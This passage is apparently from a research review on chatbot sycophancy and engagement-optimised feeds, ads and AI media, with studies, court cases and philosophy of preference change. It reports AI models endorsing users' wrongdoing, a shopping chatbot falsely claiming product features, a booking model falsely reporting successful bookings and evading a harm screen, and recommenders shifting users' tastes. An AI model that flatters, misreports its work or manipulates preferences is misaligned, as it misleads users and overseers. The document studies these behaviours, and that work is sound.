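Milder flattery was already common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, some of which involved lying or breaking the law. The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the team's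 2025 preprint, so the rates may be different for current models.

In three experiments with 2,405 Americans, the researchers then measured how such replies affect people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the two experiments, those who read the supportive reply felt 62% and 43% more in the right than those who read the critical one, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who got supportive replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got critical replies.

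In the third experiment, which was closer to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the supportive chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make repairs. They also rated its replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would therefore push it towards behaving like the supportive chatbot.

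Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral adviser in any of the experiments because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Part of the difference may be due to this harsh criticism making people more apologetic. The imaginary disputes had a community verdict against the user, but nobody had judged the real disputes in the live chats, and some of those participants may have been right to think they had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how many people went on to apologise.

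In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Many described the supportive chatbots as objective or fair. People who ask for advice often want an outside view, and those who wanted one but got only agreement have reason to object by their own standards, though people who only wanted comfort may not. The researchers explained the deception to participants in the live chats only after collecting the ratings, so they did not learn whether people still felt in the right once they knew that the chatbot would have taken their side regardless.

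### Better raters, later ratings and help with checking

The white lines fixed the robot's illusion by giving raters the information they lacked. Rewarding correct answers directly also works. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. But this method requires someone to establish which answers are correct, and there is no answer key for most of what people ask a chatbot.

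There is little evidence that using experts as raters solves the problem. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that ordinary users had missed, although they didn't identify it as sycophancy. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience and still approved many wrong answers, perhaps because they had only a few minutes. Expertise may also do little to correct a rater's own misconceptions. Shapira and colleagues suggest that ratings will favour agreement most when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since that person may believe the mistake in the question. If so, having someone else rate the answer should help, but they have not tested this conjecture.

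Another approach is to collect ratings after people know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, each of whom needed a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shopper's true benefit was −1 for a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the highest possible benefit was 1. When shoppers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but their average benefit fell below zero. One chatbot had learned to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. When shoppers gave their ratings after seeing a simulation of what happened following the purchase, training raised both satisfaction and benefit.

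The simulation doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, because it runs without access to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the shopper more optimistic about the outcome. Liang and colleagues also report better decisions and higher satisfaction in a study with real participants, although the training used language models as raters. Shopping is a favourable case, because the buyer soon finds out whether the television has the right resolution. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may wait months to learn whether an apology helped, and will never find out if they don't apologise.

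Other AI systems could also help raters by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers had seldom tried such methods on errors that training had made convincing. Wen's team did try an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it was little better than guessing on the team's own model.

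Williams and colleagues had a second language model screen the training conversations and discard those it considered harmful. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version of the screen worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began talking users out of booking, which the screen was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety training data, even when it made up three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

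Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, so as to change as little as possible of what else the model learns from the ratings. They have not yet trained a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a program used it to choose among drafts. The penalty needs a detector that can recognise agreement, even when a reply conveys it only through emphasis or omission. Any detector will make errors, and a model trained against it could learn to flatter people in ways the detector misses.

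## Feeds, advertisements and generated media tuned for engagement

Social media companies decide what to show people next based on what they click, reply to or stop to look at. This gives companies far more feedback than ratings do, because everyone who scrolls through a feed produces it, while few people press thumbs-up on a chatbot's replies. Most of this feedback comes from people who did not mean to express an opinion.

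### From choosing posts to making them

An engagement-based ranking system predicts how likely a person is to react to each available post and puts the most promising ones at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe Twitter's system as of April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A common way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum:

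$$s(u, x) = \sum_k w_k\, p_k(u, x)$$

Here $p_k(u,x)$ is the predicted chance that user $u$ takes action $k$ on post $x$, and $w_k$ is the value the company puts on that action.

Users react to whatever is at the top of the feed, and those reactions train the next version of the ranking system. Users also follow accounts the system has shown them, and writers notice which posts get attention and write more like them. After a few rounds, it is hard to tell whether a kind of post is popular because users always wanted it, because they got used to it, or because writers learned to supply it.

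A ranking system can only choose among existing posts, but a generator can produce fifty versions of an advertisement in seconds, then fifty more based on whichever got the most clicks. Each version costs almost nothing to make, but testing it still takes an audience. Suppose 3.1% of viewers click on one version and 3.3% on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an advertiser has to show each version about 120,000 times. If the better version doubled the rate from 3% to 6%, about 750 views of each would be enough.

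A test on a few thousand people will therefore detect only large improvements, and detecting small ones takes a larger audience. Dropping weak versions early saves some views. No single person sees enough advertisements for this kind of test, so a system tuning content to one person has to extrapolate from other people's behaviour. In the earlier experiments with ambiguous digits and political chatbots, personal data added only a little.

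### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether the tweets that get engagement are the ones people want. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, shuffled together.

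Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47), and they were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (0.24 each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After the ranked tweets, readers felt angrier (0.27), slightly worse about the other political side (0.17), and a little happier. The researchers had expected more happiness and less anger because they assumed a platform would want people to leave in a good mood and come back.

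When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall (0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranking makes people spend more time on the site. For politics, then, engagement and stated wishes conflicted, as one would expect if the ranking exploits users by their own standards. The gap is small, though, and reverses for the feed as a whole. A quick survey answer is also an imperfect guide to someone's standards, since a person can dislike an angry tweet and still be glad to know the news in it.

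The researchers then built a third timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing the other side's tweets. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, so people apparently wanted less abuse of their own side. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility reduced hostile content without this loss of tweets from the other side.

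There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might do better. The audit also covered only one point in time, and the ranking had probably already influenced whom people followed and what those accounts posted. If so, the chronological baseline contained some of the ranking's effect.

### Feeds and political attitudes

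An angry feed doesn't necessarily change people's attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 American election campaign. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down the feed in one experiment and added more of them in another. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished in total.

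On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers estimate that American attitudes take about three years to shift by this much. But both confidence intervals come close to zero. Anger changed by about 5 points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the survey after the experiment found no detectable effect on emotions. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

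Neither showing people more hostile posts nor showing them fewer had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, which suggests that a platform could demote such posts without losing much engagement. But the people who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. In a study of this size, that difference could be due to chance. A company with hundreds of millions of users could test whether it was, and would have a commercial reason to do so.

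Experiments on "filter bubbles", feeds that mostly show people one side of an issue, have found smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. In the first three, described in the working paper *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), participants used a site that looked like YouTube and showed real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. One version of the site mostly recommended videos from the same side as the one just watched, and the other offered both sides equally.

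In the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their opinions. People watched for only 23 minutes on average, and the study can't rule out effects from long exposure or on unusually susceptible people.

Milli and colleagues also cite a longer experiment, which replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months and found no significant effect on political hostility. The experiment couldn't measure any effect ranking might have by changing what people post, because everyone else was still writing for a ranked feed.

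These results are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw and asked how they felt about the other party, while the YouTube experiments changed the political slant of videos and mainly looked for changes in policy views. A week of seeing more hostility may well make people like the other party less without changing their views on the minimum wage. The effects were small in both cases, and neither study followed people for months afterwards.

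### Simulated users whose tastes shift

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a program to recommend political content to simulated users. The program learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, because polarised users were easier to please later.

A feed can get more clicks by changing what a user likes. Suppose a user clicks on mild posts 50% of the time. They have a 30% chance of clicking on the first angry post, but each one they see raises that chance by 5 percentage points, up to 80%. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click will always show a mild post, and will average 10 clicks from 20 posts. Showing 20 angry posts instead gets fewer clicks at first but about 13 in total. A program trained to maximise the total will therefore change the user's taste without being instructed to.

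The result depends on the assumption that exposure makes people want more. If each angry post bored the user a little, as repetition bored the herring gull chicks, the same program would learn to ration them. The simulation shows what a system would be rewarded for doing if exposure made people want more, but only experiments on people can show whether it does.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed checking whether a recommender would manipulate users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would respond to a new recommender, then penalised the recommender for shifting preferences beyond a range considered safe, such as the change expected without it. The penalised recommender avoided manipulation and still produced engagement,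 but the users were simulated, so the result shows that the method can work if the model of preferences is right.

Many real ranking systems predict only users' immediate reactions. But companies also compare versions of a ranking system by whether users keep coming back, and choose the version that does best. This can favor versions that change users' tastes, even if each version predicts only immediate reactions.

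### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has trained a language model directly on clicks and tested it in the market. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which was built for a Facebook tool that rewrites advertisers' text. Advertisers can choose the versions they like, and Meta's delivery system identifies which perform best.

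They started with past advertisements that differed only in their text. In each pair, they treated the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the preferred one, and trained a reward model on these comparisons, much as developers do with human ratings of chatbot replies. They then trained the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)\,\big]$$

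Here $x$ is the advertiser's text, $y$ is the new version and $r$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalises the model $\pi$ for moving too far from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before training. The third penalises length, because the model otherwise tended to write text that was too long.

The AdLlama trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers. The control group used a model of the same size that Meta had trained only to imitate selected advertisements. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%. Given the reported standard error, the true improvement could be from under 1% to about 13%.

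Two more clicks per thousand views is valuable to an advertiser, but it is a very small change in how people respond, and about 97 in 100 still don't click. Some of the gain may come from having more advertisements rather than better writing, because advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions, which gave Meta's delivery system more to choose from. The trial also had no group with only human-written text, so it doesn't show how much AI writing adds.

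Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. They did not report whether people in the trial bought more or were glad they had clicked. A clearer description of a useful product and a misleading promise would both raise the click rate. AdLlama learned from a single batch of old data, and the researchers suggest that a system that kept learning from its own advertisements could improve further. Such a system would also have more opportunity to find misleading promises that attract clicks.

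### Product pictures tuned for AI shoppers

Product pictures may soon have to appeal to AI agents as well as people. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) searched for edits that make AI models more likely to choose a product, house, hotel or job candidate from its picture. They started with 100 images for each task and used an image editor to make each one more appealing without changing the product, building or person shown. They then used three search methods to refine the editing instructions over many rounds. In their own method, AI judges compared two versions of a picture and explained their choice, and the losing version was revised. This was repeated until neither version had a clear advantage.

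The first simple edit raised the chance that an AI model would choose the picture by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the better search methods often added another 10 to 30. The researchers then tested the pictures on 154 people. The table shows how often people chose each kind of picture in comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

| Search method | Original picture | After one simple edit | After the full search |
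|---|---|---|---|
| VisualTextGrad | 30.1% | 62.2% | 61.5% |
| VisualFeedbackDescent | 29.9% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| Cherep and colleagues' method | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

Pictures tuned for AI models also worked on people, but most of the benefit came from the first edit. The full search clearly improved on that edit with only one of the three methods.

A second test compared the final pictures from the three methods with one another. The nine AI models chose VisualTextGrad's pictures only 13% to 31% of the time and those from Cherep and colleagues' method 54% to 77% of the time. People were almost indifferent, choosing them 51% and 52% of the time, respectively. Much of the optimization apparently fitted the pictures to preferences specific to the AI judges, although the human test was too small to detect slight differences.

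The successful edits are familiar from ordinary advertising. They added plants, warm lighting and better furniture to hotels, set houses at twilight with lusher gardens, put job candidates in business clothes, and showed products in use. Some of these edits misrepresent the facts. A guest who books a room because of an armchair that isn't there has been misled, which requires no special weakness on the guest's part. The experiment didn't include pictures by a professional photographer, so it can't show that the search does better than the best ordinary pictures.

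Cherep and colleagues tried to cancel the effect by having an AI editor even out lighting, background and similar features in both pictures before the choice. Three rounds of editing weakened the preference for the optimised picture in both AI models and people, but did not remove it from the models. Cherep and colleagues did not test whether telling people about the edits would help.

### Mass-produced images and music

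AI images on Facebook are the usual example for the view that unlimited AI content must eventually become irresistible if a search can improve it a little at a time. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examines more than a hundred pages that had each posted at least 50 such images. Many of the images appealed to sympathy, faith or admiration, such as pictures of people beside elaborate carvings they had supposedly made. One AI image had 40 million views and was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. The feed sometimes recommended AI images to people who didn't follow the pages, and many commenters did not seem to realise that the pictures were AI-generated.

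Those numbers show that AI images can reach a huge audience, but they are weak evidence of how appealing a typical one is. Suppose one picture in 100,000 becomes a hit, whoever made it. Someone who posts one picture a day would wait about 270 years for a hit, on average, while a hundred pages that each post ten a day would have one every hundred days. AI makes it easy to post many pictures, which leads to more hits even if the pictures are no better than anyone else's, and nobody notices the failures. The deception matters too, because a person who congratulates a carver on a carving that doesn't exist is responding normally to a false claim.

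Music streaming data give a better count of the AI-generated content that fails to attract an audience. In October 2026, the streaming service Deezer reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of such tracks were fraudulent, typically generated by bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If 85% were also fraudulent in 2026, people listening to AI tracks would account for less than 0.5% of all streams.

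This is strong evidence that AI music doesn't attract an audience just by being plentiful, but weaker evidence about how much people would like it if they heard it. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so listeners have to find them on their own. New tracks also compete with decades of older songs, and most new music by people gets few streams too. If many of the uploads exist to collect royalties on streams by bots, their makers had little reason to tune them to appeal to people.

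A fair test would recommend AI and human tracks equally often, label them for only some listeners, and measure whether people finish the tracks and return to them. A stronger test would train the music generator on those results, as Meta did with advertisements, and repeat the comparison.

Until someone does this, the best evidence about content tuned for engagement is AdLlama's gain of two clicks per thousand views. Gains could accumulate over many rounds of training. But they could also level off, as gull chicks' pecking did when the rod got thicker, and rival companies would use the same methods to compete for the same people's time. Nothing researchers have measured so far is close to irresistible. But a feed can take up much of someone's time even if no single item is hard to resist, and this has become the main concern of courts and regulators.

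### Court cases and European findings on addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breached the act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new content and can put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A fine could reach 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover.

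In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram and told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). In November, it made a second preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations, which can repeatedly expose people to content that harms their mental health (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The companies can contest all three preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

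The American cases have gone further. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026 (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026).

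Later that month, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from American states and territories, less than ten days into a trial. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to restrict teenagers' late-night access and daily time on its apps. Meta will also limit "likes" for teenagers, according to *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement ended the trial before the jury decided whether the states had proved their case.

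None of these proceedings had to establish how strongly a feature affects the average user. The Los Angeles jury considered one woman's history. The states argued that Meta knew its products contributed to addiction. The Commission asks whether a platform has adequately assessed and reduced a risk, and a company can fail that test even if nobody has measured the harm.

The evidence on rabbit holes also shows more about what feeds recommend than about how the recommendations affect people. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, points out that the November finding closely echoes research by the campaign group Amnesty International. Amnesty found that TikTok's feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health into depressive and suicidal content, and it collected testimony from young people and bereaved parents.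 Its tests used accounts posing as 13-year-olds, which can show what the feed offers a child but not how the content affects a child's mood. The testimony describes serious harm, but it can't show how common that harm is or what would have happened with a different feed.

The YouTube experiments don't contradict this, because they measured the political opinions of adults. A feed that barely affects someone's view of the minimum wage could still do great harm to a depressed teenager.

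Critics dispute both the science and the legal theory behind the verdicts. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the premise, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. American law generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the outcome can depend on whether a feature counts as design or as a choice of content. The distinction is easier to make for autoplay, which works the same way whatever the video, than for a recommendation system, whose effect depends on what it recommends. It would be harder still to make for a feed that generates its own videos, because the company would make the content as well as choose it.

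Experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts can measure the effect of a whole platform, but not of a single feature. If Meta introduced the settlement's new limits at different times for randomly chosen groups of teenagers, outside researchers could compare the groups' sleep, mood and time on other apps to find out how much each limit matters.

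## When a changed preference counts as shaped

Researchers can judge a limit on late-night access by measuring how much teenagers sleep. A change in what someone wants is harder to judge, because all experience changes taste. A person who goes to a first opera to please a friend may buy season tickets five years later, and few people would say the friend manipulated them. Many would object if a feed used the same method, repeated exposure, to turn that person into a devoted viewer of conspiracy videos.

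The earlier experiments rarely tracked people's tastes long enough to raise this question. Some of the chatbots' effects on political opinion did last, but the size of an effect doesn't show whether the person would approve of it.

### Choices and considered wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host takes the bowl away. A host who relies only on the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl in both cases.

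Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability $p$, and the user then carries on without thinking. The considered self remains interested with probability $q$ after each item. While it is interested, an item is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average, and watching costs $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it, but it can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. The expected number of items in a session, $T$, and the expected value of the session to the considered self, $S$, are

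$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression is negative, the considered self doesn't open the app at all. With $\bar{v} = 2$ and $W = 1$, the model gives these results:

| Content | Items per session | Value to the considered self |
|---|---|---|
| Original ($q = 0.8$, $p = 0$) | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer ($q = 0.875$, $p = 0$) | 8 | 8 |
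| Harder to stop watching ($q = 0.8$, $p = 3/4$) | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop watching ($q = 0.8$, $p = 5/6$) | 10 | 0 |

A session of eight items can be worth 8 to the user or only 2, and the company can't tell which from its length. If the company makes the content any harder to stop watching than in the last row, the user quits. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then fall to zero, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly go "cold turkey".

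Content that is hard to stop watching may also be better, so it isn't always bad for the user. Suppose each item's value rises with its pull, so that $\bar{v} = 2 + p$. The session is then worth most, about 6.5, when $p$ is 0.55 and people watch just over six items. But engagement peaks at more than 14 items, when the session is worth nothing. A company that maximised engagement would at first help its users, but would then raise the pull far past the level that was best for them, even if it meant well.

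The model treats the considered self's wishes as what the person really wants. This seems right for the potato chips, but a considered self can also be too strict, as in someone who regrets every hour not spent working. The model also assumes that tastes are fixed. If the content changes what the considered self wants, asking users whether they are glad they watched doesn't establish what they really want, because their answers may reflect preferences the content created.

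### What would have happened anyway

An induced preference shift is the part of a change in preference that a system caused. If $u_0$ is the strength of a preference at the start, and $u_{\text{with}}$ and $u_{\text{without}}$ are its later strengths with and without the system, then

$$\text{induced shift} = (u_{\text{with}} - u_0) - (u_{\text{without}} - u_0) = u_{\text{with}} - u_{\text{without}}$$

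Suppose a listener's liking for jazz, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.2 to 0.5 during a year on a music app. If it would have risen to 0.4 anyway because a new flatmate plays jazz, the app induced a shift of only 0.1. An app can also induce a shift when the liking stays the same. If it stays at 0.5 all year but would have faded to 0.2 without the app, the induced shift is 0.3.

Nobody can observe the same person with and without the app, so researchers need a baseline for what the person's preferences would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 method penalises recommenders for shifting users' preferences, would ideally use the preferences people would develop if they could take in all available content and choose freely from it. Since nobody can do that, they used a recommender that picks content at random instead.

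In their simulation, a program trained for long-run engagement scored 7.5 when judged by the tastes users had at each moment, −0.1 by the tastes they started with, and −1.1 by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. When the researchers trained the program on all three measures together, it scored 5.3, 6.2 and 4.6. Engagement was about 30% lower, but the program mostly recommended things that users would have liked without its influence. The researchers built the simulated users so that changing their tastes would raise engagement, so these figures don't show how much real feeds change people.

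A random feed is an imperfect baseline because it also influences people. If nine-tenths of a library is drama, a random feed shows mostly drama and may well lead people to like it. A newest-first feed favours whoever posts most often. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that no system that structures interaction is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. A feed that repeats someone's usual politics may therefore have caused a large shift compared with a random feed, but none compared with the newspaper they used to buy. For a chatbot, it isn't clear whether the baseline should be a refusal to answer, a blander answer or no chatbot at all.

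Even with a perfect baseline, we could measure only how much a system influenced someone's preferences, not whether that influence was harmful. A teacher who gets a pupil to love geometry has induced a large shift, and the pupil may be grateful for it. A teenager might also take up gambling without any app, so the preferences people develop without a system's influence aren't always good. Carroll and colleagues (2022) accept that their method will penalise some harmless shifts, because it lists a few changes as safe and treats every other change as suspect.

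### The documentary viewer

Suppose a viewer values documentaries at 0.7 and drama at 0.3. Feed A shows only documentaries and leaves the viewer's taste unchanged. Feed B shows only drama, and the viewer comes to value documentaries at 0.2 and drama at 0.8.

| Feed | Final taste (documentaries, drama) | Value judged by initial taste | Value judged by final taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, only documentaries | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
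| B, only drama | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Feed B scores higher by final taste, 0.8 to 0.7, but feed A scores higher by initial taste, 0.7 to 0.3. Better data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the example already specifies both tastes and the cause of the change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a general model of this problem. Developers usually give an AI system a single fixed reward function to maximise. In this model the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which the system's own actions can change. If $R_\theta(a_t)$ is the value that a person in state $\theta$ places on the system's action at step $t$, a developer could maximise any of these sums:

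$$\text{initial: } \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(a_t) \qquad \text{real-time: } \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t) \qquad \text{final: } \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the person's state at the start, $\theta_t$ their state at each step, and $\theta_H$ their state at the end. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when, as with the two feeds, no course of action is best when judged by every state the person could reach.

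Developers may commit to one of these sums without realising it. A recommender trained on clicks over a long period roughly maximises the real-time sum, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. A chatbot trained on ratings given after people read its replies is closer to maximising the final sum. A system that learns someone's preferences once and then works from that record is closer to maximising the initial sum.

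The real-time sum can reward a system for changing people, as in the earlier example of mild and angry posts. If the viewer watches one programme each evening and their taste changes after the first, feed B's total overtakes feed A's on the sixth evening. Planning only for the short term would avoid this, but it encourages clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. In the 2024 model, no planning period is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

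In one of the paper's examples, a system can show a man conspiracy theories. The first showing is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing is worth 100. Over three or more steps, the real-time sum is higher if the system converts him. The same numbers could describe introducing him to opera, as in the example of the friend with the spare ticket. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is acceptable.

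### Judging by initial preferences

A person who asks an AI assistant to refuse their later requests for fast food wants it to follow their initial preferences. Using initial preferences as the standard protects people from a system that changes their wishes instead of satisfying them, and it gives the right answer for Bob if he starts with no interest in conspiracy theories.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, then under the same standard it should keep him one, and win him back if he loses interest. A therapy chatbot that followed this standard would go on encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought that a patient endorsed in the first session. Following a person's initial preferences can even mean making them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life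 once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him at it.

The standard also assumes that people start with clear preferences. Some defenders of nudges judge them by what people would prefer if they made no errors. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that this approach conflicts with evidence from behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of their options. Earlier influence may also have shaped the initial taste. The viewer who values documentaries at 0.7 may have spent the previous year on a feed that showed little else.

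The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that initial preferences can also be uninformed in a way that thinking harder won't fix. Paul gives the example of durian, a fruit that some people find delicious and others repulsive. Someone who has never eaten it can't choose between durian and pineapple based on which taste they prefer. A transformative experience teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and changes their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child.

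Some philosophers think Paul overstates the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the reply that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling already knows a lot about being a parent. Opera is a mild case, since recordings give some idea of what attending one is like, and most people who come to love it otherwise change little. But someone who has never heard an opera is poorly placed to decide whether to learn to love it.

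### Judging by later preferences

Someone who has come to love opera can compare life before and after, which their earlier self could not do. But if later preferences always decided whether an influence was acceptable, a system could justify any influence that succeeded. For example, Bob approves of the conspiracy theories once he believes them, so his approval can't show that the influence was acceptable.

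Later approval can also result from having no alternative. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter from a book first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what they can get. If satisfying people's wants were all that mattered, keeping the fox from the grapes would not make him worse off, since he no longer wants them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

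The same may have happened to the viewer of feed B. They may have discovered how good drama can be, or they may have gone off documentaries because there were none to watch. We can't tell which from the example, because the two values always add up to 1 and a rise in one means a fall in the other. Elster observed that adaptive preferences tend to lower the value of what is out of reach, whereas people who deliberately adjust to their limits tend to raise the value of what they have. Rating the two kinds of programme separately would therefore help us tell which happened, but it wouldn't be conclusive.

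Paul's example of a person who is happily child-free shows that later approval is a questionable test even without deprivation or deceit. Suppose all the evidence indicates that this person would be far happier as a parent and glad of the choice. If later preferences decide, they should have the child, and so replace their current self with one who wants something else. Sometimes later preferences can't settle the choice at all. Nudges are commonly judged by whether they make people better off "as judged by themselves", but Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves* that after a transformative choice people might be happy whichever option they had chosen.

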